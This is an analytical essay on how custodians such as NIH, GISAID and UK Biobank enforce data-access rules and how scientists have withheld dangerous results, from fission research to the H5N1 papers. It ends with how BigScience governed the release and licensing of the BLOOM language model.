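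The breach was easy to see because dbGaP requires users to acknowledge the datasets they analyse. Anyone who read the paper and knew the embargo date could tell that it had been published early. NIH could enforce the agreement without going to court because it controlled the team's future access to the database, and the journal controlled the published record.

The retraction concerned the timing, not the science, and *PLOS ONE* published a new version in January 2011. The visible penalty was a retraction on the authors' record and a delay of about sixteen months. That is a considerable penalty for publishing three weeks early, and probably more than the team would have knowingly risked.

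The SAGE investigators published their own genome-wide analysis of alcohol dependence in PNAS in March 2010, more than five months after the embargo ended. A rival who had waited until 24 September could have published first without breaking any rule. An embargo with a fixed end date is much easier to enforce than a promise to let the data producers publish first, but it may protect them less.

NIH later gave up these embargoes. Under a policy that took effect in January 2015, it can hold human genomic data for up to six months after a laboratory starts submitting them. Once NIH releases the data, any approved user may publish immediately. NIH can impose this delay itself, so it no longer needs thousands of users to promise to wait before publishing.

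### Who gets in?

Rules that protect participants can't expire after a year, as an embargo does. Before NIH releases controlled-access data, a *data access committee* of government staff checks whether the proposed project fits what participants agreed to. Some people consented to any medical research, for example, and others only to research on one disease. Users promise not to identify participants or pass the data on, and must report on their work each year to keep their access.

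Consortia rely heavily on contracts because the law is patchy. Bernier, Molnár-Gábor and Knoppers (2022), in *The international data governance landscape*, note that no binding global treaty deals specifically with data protection, while some countries restrict the export of health or genetic data. Consortia fill the gaps with standard agreements, shared policies and access committees. These let laboratories in different countries agree to roughly the same terms, but they don't guarantee that anyone will notice if a laboratory breaks the agreement.

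### Finding one person in a crowd

Until 2008, geneticists generally thought that only individual records needed restricted access. Projects openly published pooled figures, such as the percentage of patients' chromosomes that carried a certain variant. In August 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed in *PLoS Genetics* that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could often tell from such figures whether that person was in the group. If the group consisted of patients, this would also reveal the person's diagnosis.

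At each marker *j*, the method computes

*D*ⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *R*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|

where *Y* is the share of the person's two copies that carry the variant (0, ½ or 1), *R* is the variant's frequency in a reference group of similar ancestry, and *M* is its frequency in the pool. A positive *D* means the person resembles the pool more than the reference group. One marker proves almost nothing. But people in the pool pull every frequency slightly towards their own DNA, so their average *D* over many markers tends to be above zero.

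Suppose the pool and the reference group each contain 1,000 people and every variant has a frequency of 30%. Being in the pool then shifts a person's *D* at an average marker by about a fiftieth of the random variation. Averaging over 50,000 independent markers shrinks the random variation by a factor of √50,000, or about 224. The shift is then about 4.5 times as large as the remaining variation, which would almost never occur by chance.

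NIH and the Wellcome Trust removed pooled data from their public websites around the time the paper came out. As custodians, they could do this within days, but they could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

For the next ten years, researchers generally had to apply to NIH for pooled results that had previously been public. In November 2018, NIH made most of them public again. Institutions could still mark a study as sensitive, for instance because its participants came from a small or isolated population, and NIH kept those pooled results under controlled access. Homer's mathematics was still correct, but NIH had decided that for most studies the benefit of easy access outweighed a small risk to participants. Restrictions meant to prevent harm can therefore be temporary, but somebody with the authority to lift them has to reconsider them.

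### Counting violations at NIH

The most useful early count of incidents comes from the committee that controlled access to six genetic association studies in a programme called GAIN. Erin Ramos and colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Human Genetics* in 2013 that the committee received 945 project requests from June 2007 to the end of 2011 and approved 749. It recorded eight incidents involving nine approved users, or about one for every 94 approved projects. Most were procedural, and none exposed a participant's identity.

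That record is reassuring, but it covers only violations the committee knew about. dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to 304 studies by the time NIH staff reviewed the whole system in 2014. The investigators usually kept the data on university computers, where NIH could not watch what they did with it. NIH could eventually see a paper on a forbidden topic in a journal, but it would probably not learn that an investigator had copied data to a colleague's laptop.

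NIH can suspend a user's access and require an institution to delete the data. In one of the harshest known cases, it banned a tenured professor at Cleveland State University for three years after he used data in research on race and intelligence that his approval did not cover. Other academics had complained after reading the published work. The university dismissed him in 2022, a much heavier penalty than NIH could impose directly, which suggests why NIH makes institutions sign its agreements.

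NIH tightened its data-access rules in 2025. From January, new and renewed agreements required users to confirm that their computer systems met a stricter federal security standard. In April, NIH stopped giving controlled-access data to institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban is simple to enforce because NIH can check where an institution is more easily than how it behaves. But it also shuts out researchers who have done nothing wrong, and users in approved countries can still copy the data.

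NIH also set terms that year for *generative AI*, models that produce new text, images or other data. Researchers who train such a model on controlled-access human genomic data may not release it, or keep it after their project ends, because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. The rule treats the model's weights as a form of the data. It may be hard to enforce, since a finished model does not come with a reliable list of its training data.

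### GISAID: the custodian as judge

The database GISAID restricts access to virus genomes mainly to ensure that the laboratories that submit them get credit, since viruses have no privacy to protect. It launched in 2008 to share influenza genomes and became the main database for COVID-19 genomes. Laboratories keep their rights in the data they submit. Users must identify themselves and, as The Hindu explains, agree to make "best efforts to collaborate" with the people who produced the data. These promises encourage laboratories, including those worried about richer rivals, to share quickly.

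In early March 2023 the French biologist Florence Débarre noticed that scientists at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) had uploaded genetic data from the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. She and colleagues outside China found DNA from wild animals susceptible to the virus in samples that had tested positive for it. After they contacted the Chinese scientists, the data went offline. Débarre's group informed the World Health Organization and posted a report on 20 March.

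GISAID suspended all the report's authors. In an email to them, GISAID (2023) said that China CDC scientists had complained, and that on 13 March it had asked every known holder of the data for comment but none of the authors had replied. It also objected that they had published knowing that a journal was reviewing the Chinese team's own paper. According to Science Chronicle (2025), GISAID lifted the suspension a day after imposing it. Kopp and Corin report that this was a temporary measure while the review continued.

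The researchers said they had offered to work with the Chinese team. A duty to make "best efforts" doesn't settle what users should do if the other side declines, or how long they should wait when the data bear on the origin of a pandemic. The public had already waited three years, and the Chinese team lost at most a couple of weeks' priority, because *Nature* published its paper on 5 April.

GISAID was also not a neutral judge, because it needs laboratories to keep submitting data. Its *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) praised China CDC for promptly sharing genomes of a dangerous bird flu in 2013 and of the new coronavirus in January 2020. That record is a good reason to want China CDC's continued cooperation, but it has little bearing on whether Débarre and her colleagues broke their agreement.

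A month later *Science* published an investigation of GISAID. According to the South China Morning Post's summary, scientists said they had temporarily lost access, or received intimidating calls and messages, after criticising the database. GISAID denied retaliating. It said in a statement on 13 April that its terms applied equally to everyone and that a professional compliance team handled complaints.

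The arguments resumed in 2025, this time over data feeds, which let a few groups download the whole collection automatically for public charts and family trees of the virus. In GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), it defended ending four of them:

| Recipient, as GISAID describes them | GISAID's reason for ending the feed |
|---|---|
| An evolutionary biologist | Gave login details and data to people who had not accepted the terms |
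| Developers of a variant dashboard | Kept taking data while leaving the dashboard out of date for long periods |
| Developer of another dashboard | Let anonymous users download details of over 17 million viruses |
| Developer of family-tree software | People had mostly stopped downloading the data packages made from the feed |

If GISAID's account is accurate, the first and third recipients broke the central promise not to pass data on. The fourth case is different, because unpopular data packages harm nobody. It involved Nextstrain, software that public health agencies use to track how viruses evolve. Bedford and Neher (2026) reply in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that the packages were only a by-product of the feed, citing emails from 2020. GISAID says that it offered to help produce Nextstrain's 56 trees another way and that the developer never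 followed up. Three other groups involved in the dispute joined Nextstrain in a response.

All four recipients could still use GISAID's ordinary website. The dashboard developers in the second case appealed, but GISAID's own Compliance Board rejected the appeal. Since GISAID writes the terms, runs the audits and hears the objections, an outsider can't easily tell a justified penalty from an arbitrary one. That uncertainty may deter legitimate criticism as well as misuse.

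Nextstrain last updated its GISAID-based trees on 1 October 2025, but it still updates a separate set every week using virus genomes from GenBank and its partner databases, which anyone can use. This second source limits GISAID's power over Nextstrain, but not over groups that depend on genomes shared only through GISAID.

### UK Biobank: data for sale

UK Biobank holds health records, measurements and DNA from 500,000 British volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download data with names and addresses removed, under a contract that required them to keep the data secure and delete their copies after about three years. More than 4,000 projects had received copies by mid-2024. UK Biobank then moved nearly all new work to an online platform, where researchers analyse the data without downloading individual records.

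By then, UK Biobank no longer controlled many copies of its data. Journals often ask scientists to publish their analysis code, and some scientists had accidentally uploaded participants' data with it to GitHub, a site for sharing software. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) reports that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. It also reports that in 2024 a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. In March 2026 *The Guardian* reported dozens of exposures. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. With a volunteer's permission, a reporter found that person's diagnoses using a month and year of birth and the details of one operation.

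UK Biobank stressed that the files contained no names and that it knew of no participant whom an outsider had identified without the participant's help. Rocher and Morley accuse it of downplaying the danger, since people can often be identified from such records. medConfidential (2026), a patient privacy campaign group, argues that UK Biobank had lost control of its dataset, because it had no effective way to reach the researchers responsible and was resorting to takedown requests.

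On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the project, according to an investigation the board published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered statistical help or results that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual records.

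UK Biobank staff could match the coded participant numbers in a screenshot to the project that had received them, which led them to hospitals with approved projects. At one, a postgraduate student had used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. In the remaining case, a screenshot matched a project in Beijing, but a dataset from the same seller matched one in Shanghai. Much of this information came from the hospitals, and UK Biobank could not independently verify what they said.

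The platform had blocked researchers from downloading the original files, but it let them export their results and did not check the contents. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered individual records to pass as results. None of the three listings offered whole genome sequences, which UK Biobank had never allowed anyone to download. The restriction may not be the only reason, since those files are also enormous.

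UK Biobank banned the institutions it considered responsible, including the two hospitals in the unresolved case. Alibaba removed the listings, and nobody is known to have bought the data. At the British government's request, UK Biobank also shut the platform to everyone on 23 April and emailed the news to 28,582 researchers. Some complained about thesis deadlines and unfinished analyses. Louise Thomas of the University of Westminster told the Science Media Centre that the researchers at the hospitals had "completely breached trust", but most of those who lost access had no connection with them.

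Few participants asked to withdraw. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 of them, and 158 (about one in 2,700) had confirmed by 22 May that they wanted to withdraw. Earlier news stories about Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to 166 withdrawals.

Most of the investigators already sat on UK Biobank's committees, though they hired an outside risk expert. They still found serious gaps. About 1,500 institutions could download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they deleted it when their projects ended. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running legitimately, with the last due to end in April 2027.

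UK Biobank is now adding an "airlock", a checkpoint between the platform and the outside world. Checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans an automated system for 2027. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to scan new code for participants' data before posting it on GitHub, and threatens permanent bans and legal action. The UK's data protection regulator has made enquiries into whether somebody outside UK Biobank committed a crime.

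The government responded with *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), new guidance on giving approved users access to such data. Progress Educational Trust (2026) reports that the guidance centres on the "Five Safes", a framework that considers data, projects, people, settings and outputs separately. UK Biobank had used the same framework for years, but for much of that time its "safe settings" consisted largely of a contract in which users promised to keep the data secure.

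The platform's reopening has taken much longer than researchers expected. UK Biobank first told them it would be back in early May, then planned a staged return from September. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, that return depended on outside security checks, approval from the bodies that supply health records, and each institution's compliance. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that an independent firm had cleared the platform by 22 October but that government approval was still pending. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening.

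### What detects a violation, and what deters one?

People who break a publication embargo usually reveal themselves, because they publish under their own names. Someone who sells health records or shares a password benefits only if the custodian doesn't notice, so a low count of privacy violations is hard to interpret. UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but its outside expert thought UK Biobank might never have found the Xianyu listings without the tip-off.

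Audits can find some misuse that publications do not reveal. GISAID says its audits exposed shared logins and a dashboard that leaked data, both of which involved continuing use of its own systems. A custodian sees much less of what users do with data after they download it. The coded numbers in UK Biobank's files, for example, helped to trace a copy only after it had been discovered.

The evidence on deterrence is even weaker. None of these custodians has published violation rates from before and after a change in penalties, and GAIN's rate of about one incident per 94 projects might reflect honest users, poor detection or fear of suspension. The UK Biobank case does suggest that people who are not registered users are hard to deter, because they have no access of their own to lose. The hospitals blamed two such people for selling the data. UK Biobank banned their colleagues and employers,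 who may now guard their passwords more carefully.

Losing access also means little to an institution that has finished its project and has no plans for another. That may be partly why hundreds of institutions ignored UK Biobank's reminders to confirm deletion. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told researchers that only institutions that had met all their obligations, including deletion, would regain access to the platform. If many of the 700 now reply, that will be fairly good evidence that the prospect of future access changes behaviour. But a signed confirmation can't prove that an institution has deleted every copy, so UK Biobank also plans to audit some of them.

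## Have scientists managed to withhold results because they were dangerous?

In 1940, American physicists stopped publishing research on uranium fission because they feared it would help Germany build an atomic bomb. Some of their papers did not appear until 1946. This is the clearest case of scientists withholding dangerous results, though their first attempt, a year earlier, had failed within weeks. Biologists faced similar choices over recombinant DNA in the 1970s and bird flu in 2011.

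Neither of two general conclusions fits all three cases: that scientists can restrain themselves when only a few groups are involved and a journal or funder backs them, or that their restraint lasts only until a government takes over or people lose interest.

### Joliot says no

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, worried about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his proposed chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

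In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. The dangerous information was therefore the average number of neutrons released per split. Only two groups were trying to measure it, one at Columbia University, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi, and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris.

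On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to stop publishing, and said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had given up. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea had been "Nuts!" He thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view, and Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan,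 and a group in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. Niels Bohr also joined, although he doubted that secrecy could work.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They hoped to develop nuclear power, and might struggle to get money for it if someone else published first. They also doubted that everyone would obey a pact that seemed to come from two refugees rather than from Fermi or Bohr. Finally, an American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the same discovery as Joliot's group, who therefore thought the secret was getting out anyway.

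The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic party acts, explains only part of this, because the French also expected others to publish if they didn't. Szilard thought Columbia could put pressure on the French by staying silent, since it could read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read Columbia's. Fermi was unconvinced. George Pegram, the senior physicist they had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers.

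On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted George Thomson to warn the British government and three German scientists to alert theirs. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success", but that seems generous, since newspapers were already writing about fission weapons. A pact could fail even when only two groups were making the crucial measurement, so keeping the number of parties small is not enough.

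### Breit goes to the editors

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding fission research, but those in neutral America mostly kept publishing. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a doctoral student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. In April 1940 he asked a government committee for help with secrecy, but an admiral only suggested that the scientists organise their own censorship.

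Persuading scientists one at a time to withhold results did not stop every dangerous publication. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made a new element, neptunium, from uranium. This was the first step towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. McMillan and Abelson had not noticed the connection, so even a promise to withhold dangerous results would not have stopped them from publishing.

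Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, got around this by going to the journal editors. He proposed the scheme to a division of the National Research Council, an American scientific body. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the start of June. Editors who were unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a six-member subcommittee and then told them whether to print it. Journals printed the harmless papers. The others went only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Breit recalled in the American Institute of Physics' *Gregory Breit* (1975) that Szilard was left out of his circle because some colleagues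 were prejudiced against him.

The scheme had no legal force. Smyth called it "very successful" and congratulated American scientists on their "complete cooperation". He had worked on the uranium programme himself, so he was not a neutral judge. But Weart, who used the participants' private papers, also found that Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks.

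Breit's plan was helped by its timing, as France was falling. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit also needed far fewer people to agree than Szilard had, and Joliot was not one of them. An American physicist whose paper the journals wouldn't print had few other ways to reach the whole field, whereas an AI developer can upload a model without an editor's approval.

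In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, traces how physicists' self-censorship gradually became censorship by journals, then secrecy under civilian officials, and by 1943 military secrecy. By then Breit's committee had little left to review, because most physicists had joined the war effort. Those who started the self-censorship had thought it would be temporary.

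Many of the authors eventually got credit for their withheld work. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, sent 18 withheld letters and articles for printing, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). They included two reports on the discovery of plutonium, which the journal had received in January and March 1941. Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's declassification committee, told Tate that neither he nor the authors were legally obliged to consult anyone, though it would be prudent. Many of the papers appeared that April. Despite the five-year delay, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951.

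This second attempt supports the optimist on how to reach an agreement, since a handful of scientists and editors made it work without a law. But it also supports the pessimist on how long an agreement lasts, because the scientists had to rely on voluntary restraint for at most about three years before the army took over, and their country was at war for much of that time.

### Did the secrecy make a difference?

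One withheld result was Anderson and Fermi's finding, in spring 1940, that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but Pegram, who had changed his mind about secrecy, persuaded him to do so. German physicists later measured graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

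*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this look less likely. The Germans did overestimate how strongly carbon itself absorbs neutrons, at 7.5 units against a modern figure of about 3.2. But their graphite was also too impure for a reactor. Its impurities were equivalent to about 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the graphites that Fermi's team tested. The Americans could make purer graphite largely because they started with very pure petroleum coke, and Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

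Fermi's withheld result probably mattered less than Weart thought. Publishing it could still have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, and a Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron himself within months of the faulty measurement, and the programme chose heavy water anyway.

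A paper by Louis Turner of Princeton may have been more dangerous. In May 1940 Turner predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for fission, which turned out to be plutonium. Weart calls this the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay the paper, but a few weeks later McMillan and Abelson published the first step, the production of neptunium. Nobody can say how much Turner's paper would have helped the Germans, but it would have spelled out a connection that even McMillan and Abelson had missed.

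Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. He might have reached the same conclusion from the news alone, since TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

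Flerov's letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet spies had better information. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a British report on how to build a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. Officials did nothing with it at first, partly because German troops were approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived. Soviet physicists had also relied on an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it.

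Researchers who study the episode for lessons about AI disagree about how well secrecy worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 such works, reports that Katja Grace judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best. Toby Ord is more sceptical, because Soviet spies got into the bomb project despite its security. But the physicists' voluntary scheme should be judged mainly on whether it kept results out of journals, where German scientists could have read them. Breit's committee did keep results out of journals, and it had no means of stopping spies.

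### Recombinant DNA: pausing the experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating *recombinant DNA*. Some feared that bacteria carrying the new DNA could escape and make people ill. Biologists could reduce this danger by not doing the riskiest experiments, so nobody needed to keep results secret.

In 1971 other scientists objected when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. In April 1974 Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss what the field should do. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and draw up guidelines, and proposed an international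 meeting for early the next year.

The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, so the signatories were also giving something up. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is hard to prove, since a laboratory could have done a forbidden experiment secretly. But a scientist would have gained little from one without publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach.

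In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and journalists. *Reconsidering Asilomar*, in The Scientist, called the discussions "contentious and grueling". The scientists agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories took precautions suited to the risk. In 1976 NIH adopted this approach in guidelines for the researchers it funded. Grantees who ignored the guidelines now risked losing funding as well as their colleagues' respect.

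Asilomar is the best example for the optimist. The field was small, its leaders paused their own work first, and everyone knew that a meeting would review the pause within months. NIH took over, but Berg and his colleagues had asked it to, and they designed the pause to give it time. This weakens the pessimist's point, because voluntary restraint can be useful even if it only gives someone with more authority time to act.

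But a pause on experiments is weak evidence that scientists can withhold a finished result, because someone who joins a pause has nothing to leak and can start work later if the risk turns out to be small. For an AI consortium, the closest equivalent would be agreeing not to train a model, rather than agreeing to keep a trained one secret.

### Bird flu: the board that changed its mind

In 2011, two teams found genetic changes that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which suggested that it might also spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers.

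In December the board recommended that the journals leave out the methods and other details, because someone could use them to do harm. NIH described the advice as non-binding, but the journals held the papers. Only two teams and two journals had to cooperate, and few cases would involve fewer.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers also announced a voluntary pause on experiments that might make the virus spread more easily between mammals. They meant it to last 60 days but extended it to a year. Not all virologists thought it was necessary. Virology Blog's *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (2013) called the pause an "ill-conceived move" to calm public concern.

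Meanwhile, Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers and the board reviewed them again. In March, NSABB (2012) unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further revision. According to NIH, the board had considered clarifications in the manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of disease, and security information. The American health secretary accepted the board's advice in April.

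Twelve votes out of 18 would not have met the three-quarters rule that Weitzman derived for geoengineering. But the board was only giving advice, and a small change in its membership could have changed that advice.

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which objected to publication and required him to apply for an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, according to *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020). It later granted the licence. The American board could only advise, but the Dutch government claimed a legal power to stop the paper. Scientists in several countries can therefore agree to publish and still be blocked by one member's government. A government could use such a power to withhold dangerous results, but also to keep useful ones from people abroad.

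*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the board's original advice delayed them by about five and six months. The pause on experiments lasted until January 2013, when 40 leading flu researchers declared it over, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*. By then the American government had its own policy, issued in March 2012, for overseeing research that could be misused.

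The year-long pause supports the optimist, since researchers in several countries kept to it although no law required them to. The publication dispute is harder to classify. The journals waited, as the optimist would expect, but withheld nothing permanently, because the board reconsidered and decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The pessimist would have expected a government to take over or people to lose interest. Whether this was a success depends on whether the board's second judgement was better than its first. Six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. If they were right, the delay achieved very little, because nobody could withdraw the details once *Science* had printed them.

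## Who decides on release in an open AI consortium?

The biosecurity board in the bird flu case settled its advice by a vote, but it is much harder to say who decided to release BLOOM, the language model that the BigScience project published in July 2022. More than 1,000 people took part in the project, in about 30 working groups. But Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that only one company, Hugging Face, dealt with the administrators of the supercomputer that trained the model, and that the company's chief scientific officer had the final say.

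Interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects repeatedly showed that outsiders could often help with data, testing and software, but that a much smaller group controlled the training. For example, more than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a model covering 101 languages, while staff at Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of a start-up, set its pace and deadlines.

### BigScience promised openness first

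In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two French public computing bodies discussed how AI researchers could use Jean Zay, a national supercomputer with almost 2,700 graphics processors. Wolf and the computing bodies settled on training a very large language model because companies were training most such models in private (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022). They named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values in their application for computing time.

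By its launch event in May 2021, BigScience's stated aim was a model that outside researchers could use. People who joined later could influence the terms of release, but anyone who wanted to keep the model private would have been arguing against the project's purpose.

The working groups aimed for consensus. Before moving on, they were supposed to address the concerns of everyone affected by a decision or with relevant expertise. They did most of this in writing, on Slack and in shared documents, so that people on every continent could take part. Over 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the published work from only 365 of them.

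The supercomputer's schedule limited how long participants could deliberate, because the training data had to be ready when the machine was. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often used its own resources to solve the problem. Most of its employees took part in BigScience at some point, and between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time. A member of EleutherAI, another open AI group, told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's committees took "a lot of work, a lot of time" and produced compromise rather than agreement. In a closing survey that only 24 people answered, the most common suggestions included more steering.

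Hugging Face therefore gained influence partly by doing work that volunteers could not finish in time. It also had reasons to favour release, because it runs the main website for sharing open models and its experience with BigScience improved its own software. Akiki and colleagues describe no vote or dispute over whether to release BLOOM, so their account gives no evidence that Hugging Face overruled anyone.

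Letting one company make the final decision on release avoids the unilateralist's curse, but the outcome then depends on that company's judgement and incentives. This is safer only if the company's judgement and incentives are better than those of the volunteer most eager to release.

### From charter to licence

BigScience wrote down its values in an ethical charter. Volunteers drafted it through live meetings and written comments, and few others joined in until they had a first draft to debate. The project adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for long ethical discussions but gave them less room to explain partial disagreement.

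The charter reproduced in *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) promises to release results "on an open basis, taking into account the risks". It doesn't name anyone to assess those risks or describe a risk serious enough to stop a release. Members who disagree with one of the values have "the right to object at appropriate times and places", but the charter doesn't specify what happens after they object. At ALICE, by contrast, a physicist who objects to a paper can appeal to a series of named boards.

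Pistilli and colleagues accept that a charter is hard to enforce on its own and needs support from something like a licence. BigScience dealt with the risks by writing rules for users rather than setting a test that the model had to pass before release.

The participants first considered a licence that would ban commercial use. According to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, they dropped the idea because they could not define commercial use, and because whether a use was commercial often had little to do with whether it was harmful. For instance, a free chatbot that gives bad medical advice can hurt people, while a paid grammar checker probably won't. An ordinary open-source licence would not have worked either, because it cannot forbid particular uses. They settled on a behavioural-use licence.

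BigScience dated BLOOM's licence 19 May 2022. In late June, shortly before the release, Jernite and colleagues wrote that release decisions should rest on an extensive understanding of what a model can do, and that BigScience would test BLOOM during and after the last phase of training. The project had therefore chosen its licence and announced its plan to publish before it finished testing the model.

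The plan to release BLOOM was not especially reckless, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a model of about the same size, for two years, so BLOOM was unlikely to add a completely new danger. But only an alarming test result could have changed the plan, and the charter made nobody responsible for deciding whether a result was alarming enough.

### What the licence forbids and requires

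The BigScience (2022) licence lists 13 forbidden uses. Several involve abusing other people, such as exploiting children, harassment, impersonation, spreading harmful falsehoods and exposing personal information. Others ban discrimination and manipulating vulnerable groups. Users may not rely on BLOOM for medical advice, for policing, justice or asylum decisions, or for fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. They must also disclose that text is machine-generated. The remaining item is a general ban on breaking the law.

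BigScience based the list on BLOOM's known limitations, the views of its participants, scientific evidence and drafts of the European Union's AI Act. The list doesn't cover weapons or hacking, except through its general ban on illegal use. The drafters worried mostly about what people might do with generated text, and much less about a model teaching someone a dangerous skill.

Anyone who passes BLOOM on, or offers it as an online service, must impose the same restrictions on their own users. They must also supply a copy of the licence and mark any files they have changed. The same duties apply to modified versions, including new models trained to imitate BLOOM's output. Apart from these duties, people can set their own terms.

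The restrictions cover the model's weights but not its code. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BigScience released the code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence. Someone with enough computing power and data could therefore use it to train a similar model without being bound by the restrictions.

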